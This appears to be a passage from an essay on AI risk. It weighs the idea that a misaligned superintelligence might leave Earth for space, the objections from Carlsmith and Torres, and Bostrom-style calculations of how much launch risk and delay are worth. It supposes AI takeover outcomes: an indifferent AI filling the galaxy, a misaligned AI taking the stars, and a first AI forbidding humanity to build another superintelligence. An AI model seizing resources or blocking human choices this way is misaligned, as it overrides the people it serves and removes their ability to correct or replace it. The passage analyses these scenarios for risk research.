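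*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, found several arguments of this kind. One is that machines can hibernate and repair themselves on journeys that would kill people. Another is that they could carry human knowledge and DNA into space, so something of humanity would remain if Earth were lost. Some speakers also expect AI and biological life to coexist, perhaps as parts of something larger.

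Anyone who holds this view has a reason to reject Carlsmith's premise 6. Carlsmith allows that a future under AIs might be good if they were conscious and happy, or if intelligent minds tended to converge on good goals. He doubts that they would converge merely because some goals are objectively right. An AI built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good". This is a serious problem for anyone who welcomes every kind of machine successor, because an indifferent AI could spread superintelligence across the galaxy and fill it with factories in which nobody felt anything.

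In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) responds to Musk's post and similar visions of the future by objecting that hardly anyone wants a superintelligence to take over. Torres puts the number of people opposed at about 8.3 billion out of about 8.3 billion. The number is rhetorical, but the point about consent does not depend on it. Torres applies the same criticism to people who work on AI safety, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants scientists to have time to align superintelligence and warns that banning it forever could mean a "permanent civilizational childhood". Torres expects people to resist any attempt to hand over power against the will of nearly everyone.

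Separation, with machines in space and people in charge of Earth, might not fully satisfy either side. It would avoid the handover of Earth that Torres objects to, but nobody would have asked the world's 8.3 billion people about the rest of the universe. If the AI forbade people to build another superintelligence, humanity would also stay permanently in the childhood that Alexander describes.

### Caution and speed

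If a failed AI would probably just leave, getting the first superintelligence right may seem less important. How much less important depends on what people hope to gain from it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

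(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. This says nothing about fairness or future generations, so it does not show that such a risk would be acceptable.

Suppose now that a failed AI leaves peacefully with probability *s*, and that people then live out their normal 40 years. The condition becomes

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 + *x* × *s* × 40 > 40.

If *s* is one half, the threshold rises only slightly, from 97.1 to 98.6 percent, because an AI that leaves does not stay to cure ageing. Each person loses 1,400 years of life if the AI kills everyone and 1,360 if it leaves, so work to prevent failure is worth almost as much either way.

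Separation makes the most difference to people who expect the smallest benefits from superintelligence, and they also have the least reason to hurry. Bostrom considers a case where better medicine adds only 20 years, for a life expectancy of 60. The threshold is then 33 percent if failure always kills everyone, but 50 percent if the AI has an even chance of leaving.

In most of Bostrom's examples, the best delay is at most a few years, although very high risks and slow progress on safety justify longer ones. He often favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 800 million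 people will die by then. Superintelligence could not have saved all of them, but under Bostrom's approach, the deaths it could have prevented weigh against waiting.

People who care mainly about the reachable universe would lose very little by delay. Ord estimates that it shrinks by one part in five billion a year. At that rate, cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years, if nothing else went wrong in the meantime. Even if a superintelligent AI would probably live apart from humans, these people would have no reason to hurry, because a misaligned AI would take the stars whether or not it spared Earth. They would change their minds only if they expected to approve of what the AI did with the stars.

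Separation would favour speed much more strongly if people could try again. If they built a second superintelligence ten years after the first one left, and it worked as intended, about 93 percent of people would live to see it at today's average death rate. Average life expectancy after the first failure would be about 1,300 years instead of 40, so a failed first launch would do fairly little harm. But the first AI would have a strong reason to forbid the second attempt.
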